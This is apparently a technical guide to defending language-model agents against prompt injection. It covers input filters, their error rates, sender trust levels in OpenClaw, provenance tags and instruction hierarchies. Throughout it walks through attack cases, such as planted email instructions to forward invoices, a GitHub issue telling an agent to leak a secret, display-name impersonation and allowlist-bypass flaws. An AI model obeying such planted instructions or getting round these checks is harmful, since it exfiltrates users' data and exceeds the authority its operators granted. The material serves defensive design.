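# Introducing input filters for language model agents: trust levels, stages from monitoring to blocking, and the evidence for each step

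## What an input filter does in an agent

An input filter for a language model agent is software that examines incoming text before it reaches the agent's model, and marks or stops whatever looks like an attack. An agent is a language model connected to tools that let it search a mailbox, open files or run commands, and it chooses its next step itself. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) defines such systems by four abilities: they take in input from their surroundings, plan over several steps, call external tools, and update their memory with the results. Because an agent can act through its tools, manipulation that would make a chatbot give a bad answer can make an agent email a file to a stranger.

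These filters mainly look for prompt injection, which is text that tries to make the agent follow an attacker's instructions. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual agent loop. The model receives instructions from the developer and the user, may fetch documents from a database, may reason about a plan, and then generates a tool call. The tool runs, its result goes back into the model's context (the text the model works from), and the loop starts again. Separators mark where the user's request ends and a web page begins, but nothing enforces the difference. Prompt injection works because the model processes everything as one sequence and can treat a sentence in a web page as an instruction from the user.

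An attacker using direct injection sends malicious text to the agent. In indirect injection, the attacker plants the text in something the agent will read later, such as a web page or a calendar entry, and the user may have done nothing wrong. *CAITLYN* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites the EchoLeak vulnerability of 2025, which let a malicious email make Microsoft 365 Copilot disclose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything.

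### The screening points

An input filter can check the user's message, documents the agent retrieves from a database, tool results (an email body, a web page, the contents of a file), and anything the agent stores in memory for later tasks. Tool results are usually the largest source of text written by strangers. Hossain and colleagues warn that a poisoned memory can gradually corrupt an agent's reasoning. Filtering what goes into memory may stop an instruction that would otherwise come back in every later session.

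An agent's input filter needs to check the text that tools return as well as the user's messages. Matsuzaki's *Securing AI agents*, a post for the software company Datadog, gives a small demonstration in which a user asks an agent to summarise an issue on GitHub, the code-hosting site. The issue contained an instruction to fetch a secret with a second tool and include it in the reply. Datadog's filter correctly passed the user's harmless request, then flagged the issue text when the tool returned it, which was the first point at which the attack could be detected. Because this was a vendor's test of one staged attack, it is evidence about where to place a filter and hardly any about how good the filter is. Matsuzaki also placed checks on the agent's tool calls and its final answer. These examine what the agent is about to do, so they can catch an attack that the input checks let through.

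### One email and one threshold

Suppose an agent answers mail for a firm's accounts desk and can read the inbox and send replies. An employee asks it to deal with the morning's messages, and the mail tool returns an email from a supplier. In the first paragraph, the sender asks whether an invoice has arrived. Further down is an instruction for any AI assistant to forward the firm's recent invoices to an outside address.

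Without a filter, the whole email goes into the context, and the outcome depends on how well the model resists the attack. With one, the email is scored after it leaves the mail tool and before it enters the context. Scores run from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning more like an attack, and this email gets 0.91. (All the scores in this example are invented.) The firm has set a threshold of 0.80, and the filter flags any input that scores at or above it, including this email. What happens to a flagged input is a separate choice. In monitoring mode the filter only records its result, while in blocking mode the email never reaches the model. Some products leave that choice to the developer. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) describes a service that returns numeric scores, which the developer can use to decide whether to block, pass,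 retry or log.

The next email comes from a real customer, who asks the firm to ignore her last message and use a new delivery address. It scores 0.62 and passes. If the firm lowered the threshold to 0.60 to catch attacks with milder wording, it may catch some, but it would also block her email. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) distinguishes between whether a filter ranks attacks above harmless text and whether its allow-or-block decisions are good enough for a live system. A filter can rank attacks well and still interrupt too much legitimate work.

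If the agent saves the supplier's details for next time, that note is a memory write and needs its own check. If the supplier replies with the old thread quoted, the planted line reaches the agent again.

### Counting the errors

Four numbers describe how a filter performs. The counts below are made up, but the proportions are plausible for a filter on a busy mailbox.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
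|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless inputs | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| All inputs | 116 | 9,904 | 10,020 |

- The detection rate is the share of attacks that the filter flags: 16 of 20, or 80%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags: 100 of 10,000, or 1%.
- The base rate is the share of all inputs that are attacks: 20 of 10,020, about 0.2%.
- Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are attacks: 16 of 116, about 14%.

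So a filter with a 1% false-positive rate, which sounds good, is wrong about six times out of seven when it raises an alarm. The base rate does this. With detection rate $d$, false-positive rate $f$ and base rate $b$, precision is

$$\frac{d\,b}{d\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

and when $b$ is tiny, the harmless inputs swamp the attacks even at a small $f$. Test sets hide the effect because they contain far more attacks than real traffic. Attacks make up 53% of the main test set that Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, built for comparing filters. On that mixture the filter in the table would have a precision of about 99%. Anyone who reads a precision figure should ask for the base rate behind it.

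### Rules, classifiers and judges

The score can come from three quite different kinds of machinery.

Pattern rules are the oldest kind of input filter. A developer lists suspicious phrases and text patterns, and the filter checks the input for matches. The rule engine in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) has 93 such patterns in seven categories, and it first normalises the text by converting lookalike characters and decoding common encodings. Rules need very little computation. Liang and colleagues measured less than a millisecond per check for one set. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) used 3,963 keyword indicators to survey more than 1.2 billion web pages, having rejected machine-learning detectors as too expensive at that scale.

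Rules are precise on known wording, as *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) puts it, but they miss the same attack in other words. When Liang and colleagues ran only the rule-based part of their system, it raised no false alarms but caught between 3.2% and 48.4% of attacks, depending on the test set. Rules can also flag harmless text. Shire and Kim's simple rule set flagged no harmless inputs on their main test, where it caught just 3.5% of attacks. But it flagged 337 of 1,472 harmless texts about security topics, which are common in mail to an IT help desk.

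A trained classifier is a small model that has learned from labelled examples of attacks and harmless text, so it can recognise wording that nobody wrote a rule for. It is also fast. *Gate AI* (2026), whose figures are its developers' own, gives a median of 53 milliseconds for a system of several classifiers, though the slowest 5% of checks took 571 milliseconds or more. Classifiers typically fail by learning the surface features of attacks and then flagging any text that shares them. Shire and Kim's best classifier caught nearly all attacks in data like its training set, with few false alarms, but it flagged 31% of harmless security-related prompts from public collections. Raising the threshold would not have fixed this, because in the run they examined, about a third of the harmless texts in the wider stress set scored 0.9 or higher.

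How many attacks a filter misses also depends on its training data. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, compared fifteen classifiers, with each one's threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate. PIGuard caught 95.1% of injections on a benchmark whose material resembled its training data, but only 2.1% on AgentDojo, a test suite of simulated agent tasks with planted attacks.

The third kind is a judge, a second language model instructed to decide whether a text is an attack. A judge can consider what action a sentence calls for and take the user's request into account. In tests by Liang and colleagues, judges caught every AgentDojo attack with no false alarms, but the detection rate fell to 50.0% and 63.2% on two harder sets. Judges are also slow, and each check costs money. A version of the CAITLYN system that relied on model calls alone averaged 8.5 seconds and a tenth of a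 US cent per input, while the full system took 2.1 to 2.5 seconds in the main trial. At a tenth of a cent each, screening a million tool results would cost $1,000.

A judge's accuracy also depends heavily on how its prompt is worded. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested four wordings on the same inputs. The detection rate for indirect injection ranged from 11%, with 1.4% false positives, to 93%, with 18.9% false positives. Knowing that a deployment uses a language model to check inputs is therefore of very little use until someone has measured how its particular prompt performs. A judge is also vulnerable to the attack it is meant to detect, because it is itself a language model reading hostile text.

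Most serious designs combine kinds of filter, and the order of the stages affects the cost. CAITLYN runs its rules first and sends everything they do not flag to a model. Since nearly all traffic is harmless, the model still runs on nearly all of it. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026), a study of attacks hidden in legal contracts, instead uses Anthropic's small model Haiku to screen every document and sends only the flagged ones to a stronger model. This added 0.02 cents per contract. Haiku alone flagged 80.0% of a control set of harmless text, while the pair flagged none of it and missed no more attacks than Haiku alone. This is a cheap way to fix a filter whose main problem is false alarms, although contracts are very different from an agent's tool results.

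### Why agents are harder to screen than chatbots

A chatbot turn has one input to check. According to AWS, a single agent request often takes dozens of steps. Each step can bring in new text, so false alarms add up. If a task involves 30 screened inputs and the filter has an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each one, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.99^{30}$, or about 26%.

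Liu measured the actual effect by replaying the correct tool calls for 97 AgentDojo tasks with no attack present. At its default threshold, PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the tool results, which stopped 59.8% of the tasks. Independent errors would have stopped about 70%, so the false alarms were somewhat concentrated in certain tasks. At the other extreme, Horizon-Labs, a classifier trained on agent-style inputs, flagged none of the tool results.

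One flagged result came from a task in which the user asked the agent to change a password and pay a bill. The password tool returned a short confirmation that the password had been updated, and PIGuard gave this message the maximum score, 1.00. The password has already changed by then, so if the filter drops the confirmation or halts the task, the bill stays unpaid and the agent has no record that its first step worked. A chatbot user can often rephrase a request that was wrongly refused, but an agent halfway through a job may have nobody watching, and the tool will return the same blocked text next time.

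Agents also have legitimate reasons to follow instructions they find. For example, a user may tell a coding agent to follow the instructions in a project's setup file. Wang and colleagues reviewed 41 papers on defences and judged that the defences in 34 of them could not support such tasks, because they treat the user's prompt as the only valid source of instructions. A filter that checks only the setup file cannot determine whether the user authorised the agent to follow it.

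Input filters also slow the agent down. Each check in Matsuzaki's demonstration added between 1.5 and 2.2 seconds, for a total of more than 10 seconds on a single short request.

### What limits the damage when a filter misses

Some attacks will get through the filter, and the harm they do depends on what the agent can do. Tool permissions set the first limit. The accounts-desk agent might be allowed to reply to people already in a thread but not to write to new addresses, so it could not follow the planted instruction to forward invoices to an outsider. Approvals require a person to confirm an action before the agent takes it, for instance before any attachment leaves the firm. Sandboxing runs the agent's commands in a closed environment, so a hijacked command cannot reach the rest of the machine.

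These layers also have drawbacks. Approvals take time, and Wang and colleagues leave open how often users will agree to step in and how well they can judge what they approve. The same team tested a permission system called Progent on GPT-4o-mini, now an old model. Progent nearly eliminated attacks that switched the agent to an unauthorised tool, but the agent's score on ordinary tasks fell below 0.3 out of 1. It also did little against attacks that changed a tool's inputs without changing which tool the agent used. For example, an agent with permission to answer suppliers can still send one of them the wrong bank details.

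## Ranking senders and channels by trust

A filter that looks only at wording treats a sentence the same way whoever sent it. But "Please send me last month's invoices" is a routine request from the firm's bookkeeper and could be the start of a fraud if it comes from a stranger. An operator therefore gives each sender, channel and piece of content a trust level, a rank that decides how strictly the filter screens the text and what that text may trigger. A channel is any route by which text reaches the agent, such as a direct message, a group chat, an email inbox or a tool result.

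### From a list of routes to a level

The operator first lists every channel through which the agent receives input. For the accounts-desk agent, these are the inbox, direct messages and a group room in the staff chat app, notifications from the invoicing system, the files and web pages the agent opens, and the notes it saves.

Such lists tend to leave out text that people don't think of as a message. GitLab's public database of security advisories lists two examples in OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people use through chat apps. Older versions could copy a Slack room's topic and description into the system prompt (the agent's standing instructions), so anyone who could edit the topic could add text to that prompt. They also stored messages sent between the agent's sessions as if a user had typed them, with no label showing their origin.

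Next, the operator asks who can write to each route, which is often more people than normally do. Anyone can write to the inbox, and guests can post in the group room. A notification from the invoicing system may quote a free-text field that a customer filled in.

A message's trust level also depends on how well the agent can verify who sent it. A sensible rule is that a message gets no higher level than the least trusted person who could have sent it and passed the same checks. Suppose the group room has twelve staff and one outside contractor. If the agent checks only that a message came from that room, every message gets the contractor's level. If the agent also checks the sender's account, messages from staff can get a higher level than the contractor's.

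### What each proof of identity establishes

| Proof | What it establishes | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Display name | Only what the sender typed | Anyone can copy it |
| Phone number | Control of the number when the app sent a code to it; very little for a plain text message | Forged sender numbers, numbers moved to another SIM card, old numbers given to new people |
| Stable account ID | The same account as last time | Stolen accounts; an ID also has no known person behind it until someone makes the link |
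| Email domain authentication | The domain in the From line authorised the message | Lookalike domains, hijacked mailboxes |
| Signed webhook | The request came from a holder of a shared secret, and nobody altered it | Leaked secrets, receivers that skip the check |
| Single sign-on | The employer's login service vouches for a current account | Stolen login sessions |

A display name doesn't prove who sent a message, and an agent's model can't be relied on to notice a copied one. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks probing agents that ran on OpenClaw with email accounts, a shell and no restrictions on their tools. In one case, someone copied the owner's display name on Discord. The agent caught the impersonation within the same channel but accepted the copied name in a new private one. A single staged case can't give a failure rate,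 but it suggests that the model's judgement of identity depended on what was in its context at the time. Ordinary code that compares account IDs before the model runs gives the same answer in every conversation.

Names that look official can be nearly as weak. In *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026) sorted the 470 security advisories filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026. About a quarter (119) concerned the code that receives messages from chat platforms. One recurring cause, they write, was that allowlists (lists of permitted senders) relied on identity fields that can change. For example, a Telegram user can give up a username and someone else can claim it, while the numeric ID stays with the account. The advisory count shows where reviewers found flaws in one prominent project, but not how often attackers used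 them.

OpenClaw has since moved to stable IDs. Its *Groups* states that Telegram allowlists match numeric user IDs only. On Discord, according to OpenClaw's *Discord access control*, name matching is off unless the operator turns on `dangerouslyAllowNameMatching`. This can inconvenience operators. OpenClaw's *Slack access control* warns that the agent silently ignores every message in a Slack room allowlisted by name instead of ID.

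A stable ID is only as good as the request that carries it. Chat platforms often deliver messages by webhook, which is a web request that one service sends to another when something happens. To sign it, the sender uses a secret key $k$ that the receiver also holds, and computes

$$s = \mathrm{HMAC}_k(t \,\|\, m)$$

where $m$ is the message body, $t$ is the time of sending, and HMAC is a standard function whose output nobody can feasibly produce without the key. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the request if the results differ or if $t$ is too old. Telegram uses a simpler scheme, a secret token in the request's header. GitLab lists an OpenClaw flaw in which an operator could switch on Telegram webhooks without setting that secret. An outsider who could reach the address could then forge messages bearing any sender ID, including one on the allowlist. Webhook mode was off by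 default, which limited the exposure.

Email needs several checks because the sender supplies the From line. SPF is a published list of the servers that may send mail for a domain. DKIM adds a signature from the domain's mail system. DMARC checks that the domain that passed one of these tests matches the domain in the From line. A pass shows that the domain authorised the message, but not which person wrote it. A fraudster who registers a domain one letter away from a supplier's can pass all three checks for that domain, so the agent's software must also compare the full address with the one on file. Someone who has broken into the supplier's real mailbox passes that comparison too, which is a good reason to keep even familiar outside correspondents at a modest trust level.

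Single sign-on, where staff reach every company system through one login service, is the only one of these proofs that tracks who still works there. When the bookkeeper leaves, the firm closes her account and her access ends everywhere. But her numeric ID on a hand-kept allowlist stays valid until somebody removes it.

### How OpenClaw decides who gets in

In OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, the operator first decides who can talk to the agent, then where it can act and with which tools. The model comes last, and the operator assumes that someone will manage to manipulate it anyway. The same page attributes most failures to someone messaging the bot and the bot doing what they asked.

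For direct messages, OpenClaw's *Access control and allowlists* sets out four policies:

- Pairing, the default on most chat channels, sends an unknown sender a code and ignores the message until the owner approves the sender.
- Allowlist blocks unknown senders and offers them no code.
- Open lets anyone message the agent. The operator must also put an asterisk in the allowlist, which makes it hard to choose this policy by accident.
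- Disabled ignores all direct messages.

The defaults have exceptions. OpenClaw's *Security* notes that a few workplace chat channels trust everyone in the workspace unless the operator changes the setting.

According to OpenClaw's *Pairing*, the code is eight characters long and leaves out easily confused letters and digits. It expires after an hour, and no more than three requests can wait on one channel account, so a stranger can't flood the owner with them. Approval grants permission to an account ID. It establishes who the person is only if the owner gets the code by another route, for instance when a colleague reads it out in person. An owner who approves a waiting request because the name looks familiar is still relying on a display name.

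Group chats have a separate allowlist, and approval for direct messages is not supposed to count there. OpenClaw first checks whether its policy admits the group and the sender, and by default an empty group allowlist blocks every group message. It then applies mention gating, so the agent responds only when someone addresses it by name or in an equivalent way, such as replying to one of its messages. Replying to the agent doesn't get a sender past the allowlist. Mention gating keeps the agent from joining every conversation, but it is a weak security control because OpenClaw can store a message that doesn't mention the agent and show it to the model later as background.

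Opinions differ on whether an agent should accept messages from everyone in a trusted room. OpenClaw treats a private room of family, friends or teammates as a normal place to let any member trigger the agent. Anthropic's *Channels reference* tells developers who connect chat apps to the coding agent Claude Code to check the sender, never just the room, since otherwise anyone in an allowed group can inject text. Both approaches let the same people trigger the agent as long as the room contains only the people the operator expects. In a company, people add guests and contractors without consulting whoever runs the agent, so checking the sender is the safer default.

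Permission to chat is also separate from permission to give commands. OpenClaw's slash commands are short instructions such as `/new` that control the software directly, and it reserves the most powerful ones for a command owner. According to OpenClaw, an owner can restart the system, change its configuration and approve commands that the agent wants to run. Two details deserve attention during set-up:

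- If no command owner exists, approving a pairing request from the command line makes that sender the owner. An operator who tests the system by approving a customer first has given the customer the highest level. The graphical interface asks about ownership explicitly.
- Unless the operator sets a separate list for commands, the chat allowlist decides who may use them. OpenClaw warns that an empty allowlist or an asterisk then leaves commands effectively open on that channel.

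The tools available to an agent can also depend on who sent the message. In an example from OpenClaw, the settings block shell commands for a Telegram group but allow them for one member, identified by numeric ID. The restriction stays with a request when the agent hands it to a helper or queues it, so a later message from a more privileged person doesn't lift it.

Some of these checks depend on a lookup that can fail. OpenClaw can let in anyone who has permission to see a particular Discord room, and if the Discord lookup fails, it treats the sender as unauthorised, which engineers call failing closed. One Slack option fails open instead. It normally discards messages addressed to other people, but lets them through if the agent can't establish its own Slack identity. Failing open is tolerable for a convenience setting but would be a serious fault in an allowlist.

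### Who may trigger the agent, and whose text the model sees

Even when an allowlist correctly limits who can trigger an agent, other people's text can still reach the model. OpenClaw separates trigger authorization, which decides who can make the agent act, from context visibility, which decides what surrounding text goes to the model with the request. Surrounding text includes the message someone is replying to, the earlier part of a thread and details of forwarded messages. By default, OpenClaw passes all of it on, including text from people who aren't on the allowlist.

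Suppose the accounts desk shares a chat room with a few customers, and only staff may trigger the agent. A customer posts a question with a planted instruction at the end, and the agent ignores it. Later the bookkeeper replies to the post, mentions the agent and asks it to sort this out. The customer's text now goes into the model's context, even though she could not trigger the agent herself. OpenClaw chooses the available tools according to who made the current request, so the model reads her instruction while it has the bookkeeper's tools.

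The operator can choose among three context settings:

| Setting | What reaches the model |
|---|---|
| `all` (default) | All surrounding text that the channel supplies |
| `allowlist` | Only surrounding text from allowlisted senders |
| `allowlist_quote` | The same, plus the one message that the request explicitly quotes |

The strict setting can hide a customer's question from the agent, which then can't answer it. `allowlist_quote` fits the accounts desk better because it keeps the quoted post and drops the rest of the strangers' thread. But the planted instruction is in the quoted post, so an input filter should score quoted text separately and give it the trust level of the person who wrote it. These settings cover only text that the chat channel supplies, such as the fetched replies, thread openings and pending history listed in OpenClaw's *Matrix access control*. Web pages and attachments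 need other controls.

OpenClaw doesn't count this default as a vulnerability. It treats a report that the model can see strangers' text as a suggestion for hardening, unless the reporter also shows a way past a trust boundary. This policy is defensible for a personal assistant whose owner wants it to follow the conversation, but it means a firm can't treat a lack of advisories as evidence that strangers' text stays out of the model's context.

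### How levels go wrong

The most common mistake may be leaving a default in place. By default, OpenClaw keeps all direct messages in one session, which is the conversation history sent to the model with each new message. This suits a single owner who moves between a phone and a laptop. OpenClaw warns that if several people can write to the agent, Alice's private messages would be visible to Bob. Bob's earlier text can also influence how the agent responds to Alice, because it is still in the context when she asks for something that only she may have.

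The setting `per-channel-peer` gives each sender on each channel a separate session. OpenClaw also lets the operator link one person's accounts on several channels so that they share a session. The shared session is then only as secure as the weakest linked account. If the bookkeeper's company chat account shares a session with her phone number, anyone who takes over the number gets access to the shared history.

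Separate sessions also provide only limited isolation. By default, an agent running outside a sandbox can list, read and search every session on its gateway, the central process that receives messages and passes them to the agent. OpenClaw supports one trust boundary per gateway, meaning one operator or a team whose members trust each other. According to OpenClaw, everyone who can message an agent with tools shares that agent's authority to use them. People who might attack each other need separate gateways, ideally on separate machines. Per-sender tool limits reduce what a sender can ask for, but they don't make it safe for hostile users to share a gateway.

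Trust levels also fail when an approval in one place counts somewhere else. GitLab's *CVE-2026-32027* (2026) describes a flaw, fixed in version 2026.2.26, that made OpenClaw treat people approved for direct messages as if they were on the group allowlist. Similar faults appeared in the code for individual chat apps. OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source software, records one for Signal in *GHSA-wm8r-w8pf-2v6w* (2026), and GitLab's *GHSA-gp3q-wpq4-5c5h* (2026) records one for LINE. GitLab's *GHSA-vjp8-wprm-2jw9* (2026) describes a related flaw in which approval on one of the operator's accounts could carry over to another. This pattern is consistent with Suwansathit and colleagues' finding that fifteen channel adapters each implemented allowlist checks independently.

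How much these faults matter depends on what the operator uses the levels for. OSV rates the Signal flaw low, at 3.7 out of 10. GitLab's *GHSA-25pw-4h6w-qwvm* (2026), which covers the same fault in BlueBubbles, a bridge to Apple's iMessage, reports that the project considered it a constrained inconsistency and not a breach between tenants. An attacker needed an approval first, but in a firm that approves customers for direct messages and keeps a staff room for instructions, the flaw could let a customer instruct the agent as staff do, without anyone noticing. The operator can test for it after every upgrade by approving a test account for direct messages, posting from it in a restricted group and checking that the agent doesn't respond.

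The allowlist needs protection too, because anyone who can edit it can choose their own trust level. OSV's *CVE-2026-35621* (2026), which OSV rates high at 7.1, describes a flaw in OpenClaw that let client programs with permission to write messages, but not to administer the system, make lasting changes to the direct-message and group allowlists. OpenClaw didn't check their permissions again when the allowlist command arrived through an internal route. Version 2026.3.24 fixed the flaw. GitLab lists a similar flaw, in which a client with only write permission could approve pending commands by sending the approval as a chat message. OpenClaw checked for the proper permission when a client made the request directly, but it sent the chat command through a privileged internal client.

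The agent's own model can be the lower-privileged caller. OpenClaw gives the model a tool for changing the configuration, and it used to protect sensitive settings with a manually maintained list of those the model could not change. OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* reports that the list did not keep up as the configuration grew, so a model under an attacker's influence could make lasting changes to sensitive settings missing from the list. Listing the few settings the model may change would have been safer, since every new setting would be protected by default. For most deployments, it is simpler to give the model no way to edit allowlists.

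### Four levels for the accounts desk

The table applies the procedure to the agent in the running example. A sender who lacks the proof for a level drops to the highest level they can prove.

| Level | Example | Proof required | Rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | The finance manager responsible for the agent | Single sign-on to the administration page | Change settings and allowlists; approve held actions; use every tool |
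| Approved colleague | The bookkeeper | A stable account ID in the company chat, linked to her by single sign-on or by a pairing code handed over in person; verified webhooks if the chat app uses them | Start tasks; read the inbox; reply in existing threads; no changes to settings or allowlists, and no approval of her own held requests |
| Known customer | The customer with a new delivery address | The full email address on file, plus a DMARC pass | Ask about her own orders; request changes, which a colleague confirms; no commands |
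| Stranger | A first-time sender | None | Have a message summarised for a colleague, by a model without tools; start nothing else |

The order-lookup tool should enforce the rule that a customer can ask only about her own orders. It should take the customer number from the record that matches her verified address and ignore any number in her message. Otherwise she, or someone writing in her name, could look up another customer's orders.

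On OpenClaw, the customer and the stranger should not share a gateway with the staff. The firm could run a second gateway for outside mail, with no shell and no access to staff sessions, and have it send short summaries to the staff gateway. Those summaries still contain material from strangers, so the staff agent's filter has to screen them on arrival.

If the finance manager writes from a personal email address and asks the agent to add somebody to the allowlist, the message gets a stranger's trust level. This may annoy her, but an impostor would send the same email. The customer with the new delivery address gets her usual level if her email passes both checks, and a colleague confirms the change before the agent makes it. The supplier whose email contained the planted instruction could rank no higher than the known customers, who aren't authorized to have invoices forwarded.

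These levels apply only to what senders write themselves, so a hostile email that the bookkeeper forwards in good faith doesn't get her trust level. Once the filter starts blocking, the levels can also determine how high a score it allows from each group.

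## Ranking the content the agent reads

The bookkeeper's trust level can't apply to an email she forwards, because she didn't write it. If she adds "please deal with this", only those four words are hers. If the whole message had her trust level, an instruction planted in the forwarded email would have the same rights as a request from a colleague.

OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* warns that an agent is still exposed to such instructions when only its owner can message it. It gives the same warning about automated notifications from systems the operator controls. A firm may run its own mail server, but strangers write much of the mail. The operator therefore has to rank content separately from senders.

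### The least-trusted-part rule

When a piece of text draws on several sources, it takes the level of its least trusted source. If $S(t)$ is the set of sources that contributed to text $t$, and $\ell$ gives the trust level, then

$$\ell(t) = \min_{s \in S(t)} \ell(s)$$

Suppose the bookkeeper forwards the email and asks for a summary. The agent's software splits her message in two. Her own line keeps the level of an approved colleague if her account passes the usual checks. The forwarded part drops to the stranger level, even if the supplier is a known correspondent, because an ordinary forward copies the original address as plain text that anyone could have typed. If the software can't reliably find where her words end, the whole message drops to the stranger level, and she has to make her request in the staff chat.

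The agent then writes in a summary that the supplier asks whether an invoice has arrived and gives a new contact address. The summary draws on her request, the firm's invoice records and the forwarded email, so it gets the stranger's trust level. The agent's rewording doesn't raise that level, since a summary can repeat a false claim or a planted instruction.

Next, the agent saves the contact address in memory, and the entry also gets the stranger's level. A month later, a colleague asks the agent to send the supplier a payment query. The agent drafts an email to the saved address, and the mail tool holds it until someone confirms the address. If the bookkeeper has meanwhile checked the address by phoning the supplier on a number already on file, she can save a new entry at her own level, with the call as its source. A second email repeating the address wouldn't justify a higher level, because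 the same person could have sent both.

The rule becomes unworkable if the software applies it to a whole session. *AGENTKERNEL* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a security layer between an agent and its model, tools and storage. Its example is a session with a user's preference (trusted and public), a private email (trusted and secret) and an excerpt from a web page (untrusted and public). If everything in the session takes the worst label on both scales, even the user's preference becomes untrusted and secret, and most of the agent's memory becomes unusable.

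AgentKernel would label each memory separately. It would divide the conversation into segments with known sources, extract possible memories, identify the segments that support each one, and look for the least restrictive label those segments justify. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that this gives up some safety. An attacker can write text that blurs the boundary between segments, and a memory may then get a higher level than it should, an error that labelling the whole session avoids.

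Item-by-item labels also miss text that influences a memory without supporting it. If a customer has two genuine addresses on file, a planted line might lead the model to save only the old one, and the entry would still come entirely from trusted records. The session-wide label is therefore better for memories that could later affect a payment or a message to an outsider. Item-by-item labels are good enough for preferences such as the format of a weekly report.

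### How tags are attached, carried and lost

A provenance tag is a label that records where a piece of text came from and stays with it as it moves through the system. The best time to attach one is when the text arrives, because the code that fetched the text has its source and the model has not yet read it. In AgentKernel's design, the tag holds the origin, the time, the trust level and any warnings from filters.

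The system in *SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tags each chunk of content as user input, tool output, retrieved material or a message from another agent. Its memory store accepts only additions, and each entry records the source type, the agent that wrote it, the time and a hash (a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text). *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) describes Aegis, a memory system for agents in which a program can assign text a trust level no higher than its own, so it can lower a text's level but never raise it.

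Tags are easiest to lose when text passes through the model. The model's output carries no tags, so the surrounding code has to add one, and that code can't see which inputs shaped the answer. Karunanidhi cites an argument by Yedidel Louck that attackers can exploit this in three ways:

- The agent summarises hostile text, and the system treats the summary as the agent's own work.
- A trusted tool repeats the text. For example, the agent saves a stranger's note to a company folder and later reads it back as a company file.
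- The attacker plants the same claim in several places, so that the copies seem to confirm one another.

Louck concludes that a system must bind text to its origin when first storing it, because neither the text's content nor its later history can establish how much to trust it.

Messages between agents need particular care. The older OpenClaw versions that stored these messages as if a user had typed them lost their origin. SafeHarness keeps the source type, but by default it gives messages from other agents a medium trust level and tool results a low one. On those defaults alone, a stranger's email would rise from low to medium when one agent summarised it for another. The developer should give the summary the same low level as the email.

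The same goes for a reader agent without tools that summarises strangers' mail for the staff agent, an arrangement OpenClaw also recommends. By default, OpenClaw lets every agent message every other agent, so the operator should list the permitted pairs. Otherwise a manipulated reader could message agents it has no need to contact.

### SafeHarness and AgentKernel compared

The two designs rank similar content differently:

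| Content | SafeHarness default | AgentKernel level |
|---|---|---|
| User's message | Medium | User: high |
| Tool result | Low | Tool: conditional |
| Web page or other outside text | Low | External: low, with boundary markers |
| Message from another agent | Medium | Higher if the agent has a verified identity |
| Anything a filter has flagged | Untrusted | Untrusted |

AgentKernel's fifth level, system, is for fully trusted content. The number of levels matters less than what each system does with them. SafeHarness tags content as untrusted only after a filter flags it. A second language model must then review the agent's next tool call, which might otherwise have needed only a quick rule check. By default, the filter's model-based step runs only when a pattern rule has matched, so an attack whose wording matches no rule can keep the ordinary low tag and trigger no extra review.

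The extra review also covers only the next action, while the hostile text may stay in the context for many more. SafeHarness partly compensates by reviewing all later tool calls more strictly if more than 30% of the last 20 actions involved violations. A delayed attack that causes one bad action would not reach that threshold.

AgentKernel would use the source's trust level earlier. Its model-based filter would apply stricter thresholds to low-trust sources, so it would need less evidence to stop a stranger's email than to stop a colleague's message. This is closer to what the accounts desk needs, because it doesn't depend on another filter flagging something first.

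Only SafeHarness comes with test results. Lin and colleagues ran it on 200 safety-critical agent tasks from Agent-SafetyBench, using simulated tools and the DeepSeek-V3.2 model. A separate language model judged whether each run was safe. For a standard tool-using agent in the model's non-reasoning mode, instructions planted in tool results reportedly succeeded 43.5% of the time without protection and 25.5% with SafeHarness. A simple safety policy in the prompt lowered the rate to 33.5%, and a conventional filter on inputs and outputs did not change it.

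Those figures clearly show that SafeHarness made this agent more cautious, but they can't show that it made the agent better at resisting instructions in tool results. The reported attack success rate appears to count every unsafe run, whatever caused it. Even with no attack, the judge rated 47.7% of the unprotected agent's completed runs unsafe, compared with 44.6% when tool results contained planted instructions.

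False conversation history had the clearest effect of any attack, in a test on an agent that learns and stores skills as it works. Without protection, the attack raised the share of unsafe runs from 51.0% to 71.8%. With SafeHarness, 56.0% of runs under attack were still unsafe. The protected runs used all of SafeHarness's layers together, including its tool limits and its ability to undo changes, so the comparisons don't show how much the tags contributed.

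AgentKernel is still a proposal, and Zou and colleagues write that they have yet to measure its performance and security under realistic workloads. An operator can adopt the idea of stricter thresholds for low-trust sources, but has to determine those thresholds from local traffic.

### Ranking inside the model

Model developers also rank text by training the model to give some instructions priority over others, an approach known as an instruction hierarchy. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that each policy and instruction has an authority level, and that the model should follow the higher one when two conflict. For example, a user who asks for a comic insult can override the default against abuse, which has less authority than the request, but no user can override the rule against helping to build a bomb. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should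 behave, makes the same distinction between fixed rules at the root level and defaults that users or developers can change.

*OpenAI Policies & Instructions*, a UCSF guide that links to the Model Spec version of 18 December 2025, lists the order of authority as root, system, developer and user. Tool results matter most for indirect injection. The first Model Spec ranked them last, below the user. It also told the model to treat instructions inside quoted text, attachments and tool results as information, as quoted in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. The second version also had the model ignore untrusted data by default, according to the commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*.

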